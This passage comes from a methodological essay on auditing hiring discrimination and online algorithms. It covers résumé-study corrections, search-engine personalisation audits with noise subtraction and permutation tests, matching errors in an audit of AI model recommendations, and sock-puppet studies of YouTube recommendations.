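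Employers cannot see unobserved quality in a written application, so the argument requires them to believe that it varies more in one group than in the other, and to take this into account when judging an applicant. Neumark calls this "second-moment" statistical discrimination, after the statistical term for a measure of spread. He considers it largely an artefact of the study, because researchers send résumés from a narrow range of quality while real applicants vary widely. An applicant who loses an interview because of beliefs about the group's spread has still lost it because of group membership, so the objection only slightly weakens the claim that names affect callbacks. It is a much stronger objection to the claims that employers undervalue one group or that real applicants face a gap of the same size.

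### Neumark's correction

Neumark's solution is to send résumés of different quality and compare how strongly employers respond to the improvement in each group. If unobserved quality varies widely, a better résumé makes less difference to an applicant's chances. In his model, with white applicants as the reference group, the two callback probabilities are

P(callback | white) = Φ[(βX − c) / σ_W]

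P(callback | Black) = Φ[(βX + γ − c) / σ_B]

Here X is the quality of the résumé, β its value to the employer and c the hiring standard. The two σ's are the standard deviations of unobserved quality, and γ is the effect of being Black, which is negative if employers discriminate. Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a share of the normal distribution.

Suppose, in the invented example of groups A and B, that a better résumé lowers the cut-off from 1.5 to 0.75. The callback rate rises from 6.7 to 22.7 percent in group A and from 15.9 to 30.9 percent in group B. These rates imply that the cut-off, measured in each group's own standard deviations, falls by 0.75 in A (from 1.5 to 0.75) but by only 0.5 in B (from 1 to 0.5). If the improvement is worth the same in both groups, B's standard deviation must be 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times A's. Multiplying B's two cut-offs by 1.5 gives 1.5 and 0.75,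 the same as A's, so the analyst correctly concludes that there is no penalty.

The correction rests on three assumptions:

- Employers call back everyone whose perceived quality exceeds a standard.
- Unobserved quality follows a normal distribution.
- At least some qualifications add the same amount to perceived quality in both groups.

Bertrand and Mullainathan had varied the quality of their résumés for other reasons, so Neumark could apply the method to their data. He estimated that unobserved quality varied 1.15 to 1.37 times as much among Black applicants as among white applicants, although the difference was not statistically significant. Since callbacks were rare, greater variance should have helped Black applicants and hidden part of the penalty. With equal variance, the callback gap would have been 5.4 to 8.6 percentage points instead of about 3. These estimates are imprecise, but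 they do not support the idea that unequal variance created the original finding.

The assumption about qualifications is the most doubtful. Employers may give Black applicants less credit for the same honours or experience, which is how Bertrand and Mullainathan interpreted the weaker response to good résumés. Under Neumark's method, this would look like a wider spread. He offers a partial test. If only the spread differs, every qualification should lose the same proportion of its effect. The data passed this test, but they would also pass if employers discounted all of a Black applicant's qualifications by the same proportion.

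### Names that signal more than race

A name can also indicate social class. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked people what race they associated with various first names. They were more likely to perceive a name as Black if it was one that less educated Black mothers choose more often, such as DaShawn or Tanisha, than if it was one that highly educated Black mothers often choose, such as Jalen or Nia. The names that signal race most clearly may therefore also suggest a poorer background, and researchers who avoid them may end up with names that people don't perceive as Black.

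A weak signal of race makes discrimination look smaller than it is. Suppose employers penalise applicants they believe to be Black by 4 percentage points, but only 60 percent of employers read a name as Black and the rest read it as white. The study will measure a gap of 2.4 points.

Researchers can check whether class explains their results by comparing names within a racial group. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between callbacks for a name and the education of mothers who chose it. Kline and colleagues used 19 first names for each combination of race and sex, and found no significant differences in contact rates within these groups. Class therefore probably does not explain most of the racial gap in these two studies. An auditor who used a single pair of names could not make this check. The auditor could report only that employers preferred Emily to Lakisha, and presenting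 that result as an effect of race would be an evaluation error.

### Applications that compete with each other

The formula for the average effect assumed that the response to one application does not depend on the others. In *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities are Present?*, Phillips (2019) used data from several earlier experiments to show that, contrary to this assumption, an invented applicant received more callbacks when the other invented applicants for the same vacancy happened to be stronger.

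This matters because a balanced design gives the two groups different rivals. When an employer receives two applications with Black names and two with white names, each Black applicant competes with two white applicants and one Black one, while each white applicant competes with two Black applicants and one white one. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of an applicant's own name with the effect of the rivals' names. If employers regard white applicants as stronger, and having stronger rivals helps an applicant, Black applicants gain more from their rivals and the study understates discrimination.

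The bias can also run the other way, with paired applications showing a larger gap than separate ones. Suppose 10 of 100 employers have one interview each to offer and the rest have none. Those 10 would call either applicant if only one applied, but would choose the white applicant if both did. Paired applications then give callback rates of 10 percent for the white applicant and 0 for the other, while separate applications give 10 percent for both. Both results are correct, but they measure different situations, and the gap real applicants face depends on whom they compete with.

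Sending only one application per vacancy prevents invented applicants from affecting each other's results, but it requires many more vacancies. Researchers can instead vary the mix of names at random and estimate how much the mix affects the results. Kline and colleagues assigned sex independently to each application, so anywhere from zero to eight of the applications to a vacancy could be from women. They kept the usual balanced pairs for race.

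### What changes when the name changes

Kohler-Hausmann raises a more fundamental objection to the causal account of these studies, which assumes that researchers can change an applicant's race and leave everything else the same. She argues that this misunderstands race, which most scholars regard as a product of history, including slavery and segregation, rather than a physical trait that can be switched on or off.

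Her example is a high-school diploma, which an employer may take to mean less on a Black applicant's résumé because many American cities have long neglected schools in Black neighbourhoods. Researchers could list a mostly white school for the Black applicant, but the employer might then make other assumptions about how that person got there. Either way, the name changes what the qualification means, so the two applicants match only in what their résumés list. In her view, even a carefully designed study could not isolate the effect of race alone, because no such separate effect exists.

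Kohler-Hausmann still accepts these studies as evidence of discrimination, but for a different reason. Suppose a man and a woman apply with identical résumés and wearing identical skirts, and employers reject the man more often. Whether this is discrimination depends on what employers may fairly expect men and women to wear, which the comparison cannot show. Résumé studies seem conclusive because most people already agree that applicants with those qualifications deserve equal treatment.

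One reply is that the treatment is a signal of race, not race itself. The researchers assign names at random, so they measure the effect of an employer seeing one name instead of another, including any assumptions the employer makes about schools or neighbourhoods. This interpretation preserves the causal claim, but researchers must give up trying to separate race from everything people associate with it.

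Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) point out that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, the American legal term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Whether the two are equivalent can matter a great deal in court. Kline and colleagues have a fairly strong case for equating them in hiring. They note that an employer whose decision depends on an applicant's perceived race has nominally violated the Civil Rights Act, whatever the motive. Where the law or public opinion is less settled, an auditor has to argue separately that the difference in treatment is wrong.

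### When software makes the decision

An auditor can often submit the same résumé to a screening program twice, changing only the name, whereas a recruiter would notice the duplicate. If the program always gives the same answer to the same input and keeps no memory of earlier requests, the auditor observes both Yᵢ(W) and Yᵢ(B), and can measure the name's effect on the program's response to that résumé without random assignment. The auditor still needs a sensible selection of résumés to generalize from the results.

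The unequal-variance problem is easier to handle when auditing a program. If the program reveals its scores, the auditor can compare them directly instead of relying on who passes a threshold. If it returns only a yes or no, the auditor can easily test résumés from very weak to very strong. However, which group the program favours may still depend on the strength of the résumé. A program trained to predict who will exceed a performance standard could learn that group B varies more than group A. It would then favour B among weak résumés and A among strong ones, and an audit that used only weak résumés would miss the preference for A.

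Names are just as ambiguous in audits of algorithms. A program that has learned from past hiring decisions may respond to the class associations of a name, and résumé tests of language models have the same problem. A separate field for sex only partly removes the auditor's need to rely on names. The job-site auditors called every applicant Kim, so they would miss a site that ignored the stated sex and inferred it from first names.

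Interference between applications disappears if the program scores each one separately, but remains if it ranks applicants for a limited number of places, since moving one up moves another down. Repeated requests can also affect each other, as when an earlier search changes the results of a later one.

Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies to software as much as to people. Some researchers have tried to answer it with path-specific methods, described in an essay in Phenomenal World (2019). The analyst draws a diagram of how race affects other attributes and the final decision, and then allows only the effects along paths judged fair. One path might run from race through school quality to a test score. But the analyst has to assume that the diagram is correct, a difficulty that *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) raises.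 Someone also has to decide which paths are fair, which is again a moral question.

Many decisions involve both software and people, and an auditor cannot tell from callbacks which caused a gap. Kline and colleagues found that racial gaps varied little between the outside companies whose systems ran the firms' hiring websites. They concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between firms. That comparison could not rule out a bias common to all the systems. To test for such a bias, an auditor would need to see the software's output before a recruiter acts on it.

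## Scripted queries and how to tell an effect from noise

In a scripted-query audit, a program sends a fixed list of requests to a search engine, an online shop or an API and records the answers. Search engines are the most common target, accounting for 25 of the 62 audits that Bandy reviewed.

The auditor can repeat a query hundreds of times and change only one thing, such as the location of the connection. But few online services always give the same answer to the same input, so a difference in the results doesn't prove that the change caused it. Two people who make the same search from the same place at the same moment may see different pages.

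### Measuring noise with identical accounts

*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) set out a solution that later auditors adopted. A first version appeared in 2013. People were then worried about "filter bubbles", in which users see only what an algorithm expects them to want, but hardly anyone had measured how far search engines tailored their results.

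To test whether Google personalised results by gender, researchers created four accounts: one male, one "other" and two female. The two female accounts had the same settings and made the same searches at the same time, so any difference between their results was noise. The researchers could attribute a difference to gender only if the male or "other" account's results differed from the female accounts' by more than this noise.

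The researchers also tried to keep the noise low, because a small effect is hard to see against a noisy background. They identified five sources:

| Source of noise | Why identical queries differ | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The search engine keeps updating its index | All accounts send the same query at the same moment |
| Location | The search engine infers the user's location from the internet address | All accounts use addresses from the same small block |
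| Data centre | Different data centres may hold different versions of the index | All queries go to one fixed server address |
| Operator experiments | The company alters some results to see whether users click on them more | None, but the duplicate account helps to measure the effect |
| Carry-over | The previous query influences the results of the next one | The program waits 11 minutes between queries |

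One study compared pages of search results using the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of results that appear on both pages divided by the number that appear on either. Two pages of ten results with nine in common have an index of 9/11, or 0.82. The index averaged about 0.9 for the same query on consecutive days and, on Google, 0.91 for simultaneous searches from different American states. An auditor who searched from Massachusetts on Monday and from California on Tuesday could therefore mistake a day's ordinary changes for an effect of location.

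One search could affect the results of the next. After a search for "hawaii", a search from Boston for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters also brought up its shops in Hawaii. To find out how long this carry-over lasted, the researchers searched for one term, waited, and searched for another, while a separate browser searched only for the second term. When they waited less than ten minutes, the two browsers shared about seven of ten results. After ten minutes the effect disappeared, which is the reason for the 11-minute wait between searches. They found no carry-over on Bing or DuckDuckGo.

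Location caused a less predictable problem. The researchers rented 22 machines in an Amazon data centre in Virginia, and Google sent British links to nine of them, probably because a database wrongly placed their IP addresses in the United Kingdom. If the treated accounts had happened to use those nine machines, the treatment would have seemed to have a large effect.

### Subtracting the noise

Suppose an auditor suspects that an online shop treats people with Apple computers differently. The auditor sends the same searches at the same time from three browsers. One reports an Apple computer, and the other two report identical Windows computers. The Apple browser's results differ from those of a Windows browser in 15 percent of positions, while the two Windows browsers differ from each other in 10 percent:

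difference attributable to the treatment = 15% − 10% = 5 percentage points

Without the second Windows browser, the auditor would have reported an effect three times too large. Subtracting the noise slightly underestimates the effect, because noise and the treatment sometimes change the same position, which then counts only once. If the two act independently, the treatment alone would change 5.6 percent of positions.

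Hannák and colleagues applied this subtraction to real users. Through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, they recruited 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts. Each participant's browser made 80 searches through the researchers' server, which also sent each query from two fresh accounts to measure the noise. On Google, participants' results differed from a fresh account's 11.7 percentage points more often than the two fresh accounts' results differed from each other. On Bing, the gap was 15.8 points. *Exposing Inconsistent Web Search Results with Bobble*, a search audit from the same period, describes the Google figure as a chance of less than 12 percent that any given position on the first page is personalised, which is different from the share of users who receive personalised results.

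Encryption was a confounder in the Google comparison. Google rejected encrypted searches sent through the researchers' server, so participants used an unencrypted connection, while the fresh accounts used an encrypted one. In a week-long pilot, the results from two encrypted browsers had an average Jaccard index of 0.998, compared with 0.95 for an encrypted and an unencrypted browser. Encryption therefore affected which results appeared by more than the noise, although Hannák and colleagues considered its effect smaller than the noise. Their view is correct only for the order of the results, which varied considerably even between identical browsers. The difference in connection may therefore explain part of the 11.7 points. But Google also switched off some personalisation for unencrypted searches, which would have made the measured difference smaller.

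The researchers then used invented accounts to find out what caused the personalisation. Most experiments ran the same 120 queries every day for up to 30 days. Only login status and the location of the connection had a measurable effect. Age, gender, browser, operating system and past searches made no difference beyond the noise. In one test, accounts searched for news 24 times a day and always clicked on the same news site, but that site did not rise in their results.

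These figures come from American searches in English in late 2012 and early 2013. Most of the personalisation that the researchers saw in real users' Google results was by location, even though all the participants' searches reached Google from the same internet address. Google presumably got their locations from their accounts. An invented account a few weeks old contains little such information, so the experiments may have missed kinds of personalisation that depend on years of use.

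### How many accounts an audit needs

Most of the experiments with invented accounts had only one duplicate, so the thousands of results it supplied all came from a single account. If Google had placed a treated account in a month-long experiment of its own, that experiment might have affected every result from the account, and the auditors could not have distinguished its effect from that of the treatment. Using several accounts in each group makes such a coincidence less likely to mislead auditors.

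Suppose the auditor of the shop creates eight accounts and draws lots to decide which four will report an Apple computer. The average prices on the results pages are 102, 107, 109 and 112 euros for the Apple accounts and 96, 99, 101 and 103 euros for the Windows accounts. The group averages differ by 7.75 euros.

If the type of computer made no difference, each account would have seen the same prices in either group. There are 70 equally likely ways to choose four of the eight accounts by lot. A *permutation test* calculates the gap for each of these arrangements and counts those with a gap at least as large as the real one. Here there are two, the real arrangement and the one in which the accounts with 102 and 103 euros swap groups. The one-sided p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large in the suspected direction if the treatment has no effect, is therefore 2/70, or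 0.029.

Even if all four Apple accounts had seen higher prices than all four Windows accounts, the p-value would have been 1/70. With eight accounts it cannot be any lower, however large the gap:

| Accounts per group | Possible arrangements | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.001 |

A permutation test with two accounts per group cannot reach significance at the 5 percent level. The test requires the auditor to assign the accounts at random and prevent them from influencing one another, but it does not require prices to follow a normal distribution. AdFisher, a tool for experiments on advertising, automates such tests.

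Auditors often try to get around a shortage of accounts by collecting more results from each. As with the repeated visits to the job-site pairs, this helps much less than it seems, because results from the same account tend to resemble each other. The *within-account correlation* measures this resemblance. It is 0 if results from one account are no more alike than results from different accounts, and 1 if they are all the same. For m accounts with k results each and a correlation of ρ, the data are worth this many independent results:

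effective number = (m × k) / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

If ten accounts return 1,000 results each, and results from the same account have a correlation of only 0.05, the 10,000 results carry about as much information as 10,000/50.95, or 196, independent results. Collecting more results from these ten accounts could never raise that number above 200. Twenty accounts with 100 results each would be equivalent to about 336 independent results, with only a fifth of the data.

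This can change the conclusion. Suppose the 15 and 10 percent in the shop audit each came from ten separate accounts with 1,000 results per account. An analyst who treats the results as independent gets a standard error of less than 0.5 percentage points, which makes the 5-point gap look far too large to be due to chance. With the effective numbers, the standard error is about 3.3 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

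Hannák and colleagues used a chi-squared test to compare real users' results. The test assumes independent observations, but each user contributed 80 searches. Their main finding very probably holds anyway, because with a correlation of 0.05 between results from the same user, the 16,000 Google searches from 200 people would still be equivalent to about 3,200 independent ones.

### When an audit finds nothing

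*Power* is the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists. Suppose the shop's treatment of Apple users raises the share of positions that change by 5 percentage points above noise alone, and the standard error is 3.3 points. An estimate is significant at the usual 5 percent level only if it exceeds about 6.5 points, which would happen in about a third of such audits. In the other two-thirds, a careless auditor would wrongly conclude that the shop treats all computers alike.

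Low power also inflates the effects that audits do find. If the true effect is 5 points and an estimate must exceed 6.5 to be significant, publishing only significant findings will make the published effects too large. The auditor would need about 35 accounts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point effect.

An auditor who measured a gap of 5 points with ten accounts per group should report the 95 percent confidence interval, which runs from −1.5 to 11.5 points. The data are consistent with no effect and with an effect twice as large as the estimate. Auditors can call an effect negligible only if the whole interval lies within a range they defined as unimportant beforehand, ideally in a preregistered plan.

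Hannák and colleagues wrote that they could identify only positive instances of personalisation and could not claim its absence, since they had tested a limited set of features and search terms. For *Location, Location, Location* (2015), Kliman-Silver, Hannák and colleagues sent 240 queries to Google from dozens of simulated locations in the United States, with each query sent twice at the same time from each place. Results for local searches such as "airport" varied with location far more than noise could explain. For politicians' names and controversial topics, the differences were so close to the noise that the researchers found it difficult to attribute them to personalisation. This counts against the idea that Google was showing people in different states very different pages about abortion, though it does not rule out a small effect.

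### Many tests and tiny effects

An auditor who tests many features risks the opposite error, a false alarm. As in the job-site example, 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level give a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm when no feature has an effect.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent. The stricter threshold also lowers each test's power. With four or five accounts per group, a permutation test cannot produce a p-value below 0.0025, so the auditor would need at least six per group.

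The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant findings, as Kline and colleagues also did when they flagged discriminating employers. The auditor sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with k × 0.05/m. The auditor then finds the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and counts the first k results as significant. The procedure suits an audit that screens many features for further study. Bonferroni is the better choice if a single false accusation would do serious harm.

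An auditor also has to decide how large a difference must be to matter, as the job-site auditors did with their 500 euros. Suppose the auditor collects a million independent comparisons in each group, and 10.1 percent of positions differ in treated pairs and 10.0 percent in identical pairs. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to one position in a thousand, which few users would notice.

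The position that changes also matters. Hannák and colleagues found that the top result changed on 5 percent of personalised Google pages, while the seventh changed on 33 percent. When the top result did change, the new one had usually moved up from second place. An average over ten positions gives such a swap the same weight as any other difference, although people look mostly at the top of the page. The researchers also did not examine whether the different websites contained different information, and a user who gets the same news story from another newspaper loses very little.

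### Noise in later search audits

Auditors cannot take their noise level from an earlier study. Kliman-Silver and colleagues found much more noise in local searches than earlier work had led them to expect. About a quarter of this noise came from embedded maps, which often appeared on one page but not on its duplicate.

The 11-minute rule is based on carry-over that Hannák and colleagues measured on Google in autumn 2012, and carry-over may no longer last ten minutes. Hoang (2015), in *Domain-specific queries and Web search personalization*, adopted both the waiting time and the fixed server address. Other auditors delete the browser's stored data after each query instead. *Googling the Big Lie* (2024), an audit of search results about the 2020 American election, did this with 360 automated browsers running at the same time. Deletion works only if the search engine cannot recognise the user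 by other means, such as the internet address. An auditor can check whether it works by repeating the original carry-over experiment.

In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google and compared the ordinary results with the sources of AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above them. The two lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.18. The researchers could attribute this low overlap to a difference between the systems rather than to noise, because two runs of the same system differed much less. The overviews were still less consistent between runs than the ordinary results.

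Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, asked four AI assistants for restaurants, cafés and bars in two areas of Bali. When the same assistant received the same question again, the average Jaccard index between the two sets of venues was 0.22 to 0.45, depending on the assistant. Answers collected two weeks later differed from the originals about as much as answers from the same week differed from each other. Without the same-week repeats, an auditor might have concluded that the recommendations had changed over time.

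The search company DuckDuckGo ran a study without this comparison. For *Measuring the "Filter Bubble"*, volunteers across the United States searched Google for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations" at 9 p.m. Eastern time on 24 June 2018, first in private browsing mode and then in normal mode. The company collected 87 complete sets of results and attributed the differences to personalisation. Google, DuckDuckGo's main competitor, called significant personalisation a myth, according to Search Engine Land's *DuckDuckGo study says Google search personalization perpetuating ‘filter bubble’*.

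The volunteers searched at the same time, which removed one source of noise. But they were in different places, and different data centres or operator experiments may have affected their results. Because everyone used private mode first, the comparison between the two modes also includes any effect of time or of the earlier searches. Two simultaneous private searches from each volunteer's connection would have shown how much of the variation was noise.

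Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Gatekeeping*, did include identical browsers, and their findings differ from the earlier ones. Their automated browsers visited 20 news pages and then searched for topics related to the Israel–Palestine conflict. After these visits, results varied more on Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, but the increase was statistically significant only on Google. The researchers concluded that search engines such as Google and DuckDuckGo might not follow their own personalisation policies, but their evidence on browsing history supports this only for Google.

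Hannák and colleagues had found no such effect on Google. Google may have changed in the decade between the studies, or it may treat news about a war differently from popular everyday searches. The statistics may also explain part of the difference. Damião and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, but they compared pairs of browsers with a test that assumes independent observations. Each browser belongs to several pairs, so the observations are not independent and the p-values may be too small.

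### Faults in collecting and reading the answers

Comparing identical accounts reveals random variation but not a fault that affects all accounts the same way, such as a program that misreads every page. It can also falsely reassure auditors when a fault affects the treated group more than the control group.

Programs that read web pages stop working properly when the operator changes the layout. Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2021), in *Scaling up Search Engine Audits*, had to revise their software several times over 15 rounds of data collection, for example when Google began requiring users to respond to a cookie notice. They also recorded *coverage*, the share of automated browsers that returned at least one page of results. In October 2020, coverage for Google's text results was 99 percent with Firefox but 30 percent with Chrome, partly because Google more often recognised the Chrome browsers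 as automated.

If an auditor had given the treatment to the Chrome browsers, the remaining 30 percent might have differed from the Firefox group for reasons unrelated to the treatment. Auditors should therefore report coverage for each group and use the same mix of browsers in both.

It can also be unclear what a missing answer means. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), a study of product recommendations, recovered an AI Overview from 134 of 351 Google searches. In the other 217, Google may have shown no overview, or the program may have failed to read it. An auditor who counts all 217 as searches without an overview would mistake any such failures for Google's behavior. Checking a sample of saved screenshots by hand would show how often the program failed.

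Leaving out unreadable answers can hide a difference, as deleting the vacancies without a salary did in the job-site example. *KBF* (2026) describes a way to check whether an API runs the same language model as a trusted reference. The auditor asks both for numerical facts and concludes that the models differ only if their answers disagree more often than the reference's repeated answers disagree with each other. The program retries badly formatted answers and excludes any that remain unreadable, which prevents a formatting fault from being mistaken for a different model. But if the suspect API produces far more unreadable answers than the reference, that may be evidence that the models differ.

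### When the interface is not what users see

An API is convenient because it returns data with no page layout to decode. But its results may differ from those the operator shows the public. Hannák and colleagues avoided search APIs for this reason.

The problem has become more serious with chatbots. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent 117 real shopping questions to the public ChatGPT and Gemini websites, and sent each question to the corresponding API a fraction of a second after the website answered. On average, the website and the API shared only 12.0 percent of their cited domains for ChatGPT and 14.8 percent for Gemini.

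A chatbot may cite different sources when someone asks the same question twice on its website, so these low figures alone do not show that the API behaves differently. The researchers sent every question three times, so they could compare the overlap between website and API with the overlap between repeated requests to the website. The low figures could also come from a difference in models, because ChatGPT's website did not show which model it used for logged-out visitors and the researchers had to choose the API model that seemed closest.

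An auditor can't always remove the discrepancy by changing the API's settings. According to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), the controls that providers offer were not enough to reproduce the public interfaces' behaviour. The auditor may be unable to see or set other components between the model and the user, such as web search, personalisation and later editing of the answer. An API audit can still answer questions about the API, which many companies build into their own products. To draw conclusions about what the public sees, the auditor has to collect at least a sample from the public page.

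### A matching error in the restaurant audit

Even complete and correctly recorded answers can lead to a false finding if the auditor links them to the wrong data. Pitenin's audit, a well-documented example, compared 2,208 answers from the four assistants with a list of 4,776 venues in the two areas of Bali to find what distinguished the recommended venues. At least 85.6 percent of the venues were never recommended.

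Pitenin used an *odds ratio* to test whether being listed in Foursquare's open database of places helped a venue get recommended. The odds of a recommendation are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the ratio divides the odds for listed venues by the odds for unlisted ones. A ratio of 1 means no association. The preliminary ratio was 1.70, which suggested that listed venues had 70 percent higher odds of being recommended.

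A program calculated this figure by matching the names in the answers to the venues on the list. Assistants use nicknames, old names and different spellings, so the program missed some matches, especially for venues that were not on Foursquare. Those venues looked as if no assistant had recommended them. After Pitenin corrected the matching, the ratio fell to 0.84, although the answers had not changed.

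An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the assistants recommend 20 of 100 listed venues and 20 of 100 unlisted ones, so the true odds ratio is 1. If the program recognises all 20 listed venues but only 13 of the unlisted ones, the measured ratio is

(20/80) / (13/87) = 1.67

The program has missed only seven names, yet the listing now seems to raise the odds by two-thirds. If it had missed seven names in each group, the ratio would have stayed at 1. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough. Pitenin estimated from a sample of 100 mentions that the corrected matching was right about 98 to 99 percent of the time, but an auditor also needs to know whether the remaining errors are more common in one group than the other.

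The 95 percent confidence interval for the corrected ratio runs from 0.63 to 1.13, so the data are consistent with a moderate disadvantage, no association or a small advantage for venues listed on Foursquare. The corrected ratio therefore does not show that a listing harms a venue, but the data are evidence against an advantage as large as the original 1.70.

A second error came from how Pitenin compiled the list of venues. Pitenin had added 70 venues because the assistants mentioned them, but the request that retrieved their details left out opening hours. This made venues with stated opening hours seem less likely to be recommended, with an odds ratio of 0.54. The false association remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits chance findings but does not correct faulty data.

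The correction did change the conclusion about recent reviews. Venues with a larger share of recent reviews had an odds ratio of 1.41, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.96. This result would be significant on its own, but its p-value was the sixth smallest of the nine factors tested, so it had to be below 6 × 0.05/9, or 0.033. It narrowly missed that threshold, and Pitenin called the result suggestive.

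Norly, the company that funded and conducted the audit, sells tools for managing reviews and visibility in AI answers, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. Pitenin had preregistered the analysis and reported both errors. If the paper had given only the first odds ratio, readers could not have found the mistake from the statistics, because a larger sample with the same matching errors would have made the false result look more certain.

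## Automated accounts on personalised feeds

Hannák and colleagues found that past searches had no lasting effect on Google's results. Video sites and social networks rely far more on what a user has watched or liked, so an auditor who uses a browser with no history sees only what the site shows new visitors. Auditors therefore give their sock puppets a history and record how the feed changes.

Much of this work concerns whether YouTube leads viewers towards extremist videos. According to The Markup's *Investigating YouTube’s Ideological “Rabbit Hole”* (2022), the debate began after the 2016 American election. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, reported that more than 80 percent of YouTube's recommended videos favoured Donald Trump, whether the first search was for "Trump" or "Clinton".

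### Two answers about YouTube

Three years later, two teams published studies that seemed to contradict each other. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) sorted 349 channels into ordinary media and three political communities, from mildest to most extreme: the "Intellectual Dark Web", the "Alt-lite" and the white-supremacist "Alt-right". The researchers collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated viewers following them. These viewers could get from the milder communities to the Alt-right through YouTube's channel recommendations, but not through its video recommendations.

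The team also traced 72 million comments. Of the people who had commented only on the two milder communities in 2016 and were still active in 2018, 15.6 percent commented on Alt-right videos that year. In a comparison group from media channels, 5.4 percent did. Some viewers evidently moved towards the extreme, but comments can't show whether recommendations were the cause.

In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) sorted nearly 800 political channels into groups and estimated how much traffic YouTube's recommendations sent from each group to the others. They concluded that the algorithm favoured mainstream media over radical channels.

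The two results conflict less than the headlines suggest because the teams measured different things. Suppose that 60 percent of the recommendations beside a mild political video lead to mainstream news and 2 percent to extremist videos. An auditor who measures where most traffic goes will conclude that the site steers viewers towards the mainstream. But a viewer who picks one recommendation at random on each of 20 visits has a 33 percent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of reaching an extremist video at least once, so an auditor who tests whether viewers can reach such videos will find that they can.

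Neither Ribeiro and colleagues nor Ledwich and Zaitsev collected personalised recommendations. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that personalisation might change the results completely. Ledwich and Zaitsev did not expect a drastic difference between anonymous and logged-in users, according to Quartz's *It’s hard to know if YouTube’s algorithm promotes radicalization*, but they relied on the developers' description of the algorithm. McCann, in *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, rewrote their abstract to cover only new users without a viewing history. Their data support claims only about such users, and the same limit applies to the recommendations Ribeiro and colleagues collected.

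Later auditors gave their accounts a history. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* reports an experiment in which YouTube promoted extreme content to accounts that had engaged with far-right videos. *Auditing the audits* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2024) describes a much larger study by Haroon and colleagues (2023), which used 100,000 sock puppets and showed that YouTube recommends ideologically congenial videos to partisan users.

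Unlike real viewers, those puppets followed recommendations blindly. *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) describes a simulation in which a viewer who always accepted the next recommendation saw more and more niche content, whereas the system reduced niche content for viewers who chose according to their own preferences. Haroon and colleagues' result is good evidence of what YouTube offers to an account with a partisan history, but much weaker evidence of what people end up watching. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) observed real users and found that those who watched extremist channels had mostly sought them out.

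### From an empty account to a recommendation tree

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether YouTube recommends more obscure videos to people who have watched flat-earth videos than to people who have watched rebuttals of them. The audit has five steps:

1. Create the accounts. The auditor sets up identical new accounts and draws lots to decide which will watch flat-earth videos.
2. Train them. Each puppet plays a fixed list of videos, called the training set, from which the site can infer its interests.
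3. Start from a seed. All the puppets then play the same video, so that any difference in what follows comes from the training.
4. Record the recommendations. The program stores the list beside the seed video, picks one entry by a fixed rule, plays it, stores the next list and so on.
5. Compare. The auditor checks whether the two groups' lists differ by more than the lists of identically trained puppets.

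The lists branch out from the seed like a tree. A puppet cannot go back up and try another branch, because every video it has played may influence the next list. Each path therefore needs its own puppet. With 40 recommendations per video, a tree ten levels deep has 40¹⁰ paths, or about 10 quadrillion. An auditor can follow only a few of them, and the rule for choosing them can affect the result.

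The other steps also involve choices with no obvious right answer. Real accounts cost money and often require a phone number, and playing hour-long videos to the end takes thousands of hours of computer time. Auditors therefore take shortcuts, usually without knowing whether these affect the recommendations.

### Which shortcuts matter on YouTube

Chandio and colleagues tested the shortcuts one at a time. They built two training sets of 32 videos each. One contained fringe videos from online forums about topics such as the flat earth, averaging 25,000 views. The other contained popular videos on the same topics, such as rebuttals, averaging 5.9 million views. The seed was either a fringe video with 7,100 views or a popular one with 3.8 million.

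For each tree, five identically trained puppets followed different paths to a depth of ten videos. One always took the first recommendation, one always took the last, and three followed preselected paths in between. Puppets in the two groups being compared reached the same position in their trees within a few seconds of each other, so new uploads could not explain a difference between the groups. The researchers collected 96 trees, usually four for each setting in a comparison.

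They measured how popular the recommended videos were, how many different channels they came from and how similar their topics were. The table shows the results for popularity. Each effect is the average difference between puppets with different settings minus the average difference between puppets with the same setting.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on average views, in millions | 95% confidence interval |
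|---|---|---|
| Seed, after popular training videos | 1.51 | 0.73 to 2.31 |
| Seed, after fringe training videos | 2.87 | 2.68 to 3.05 |
| Training set, with a popular seed | 0.84 | 0.34 to 1.33 |
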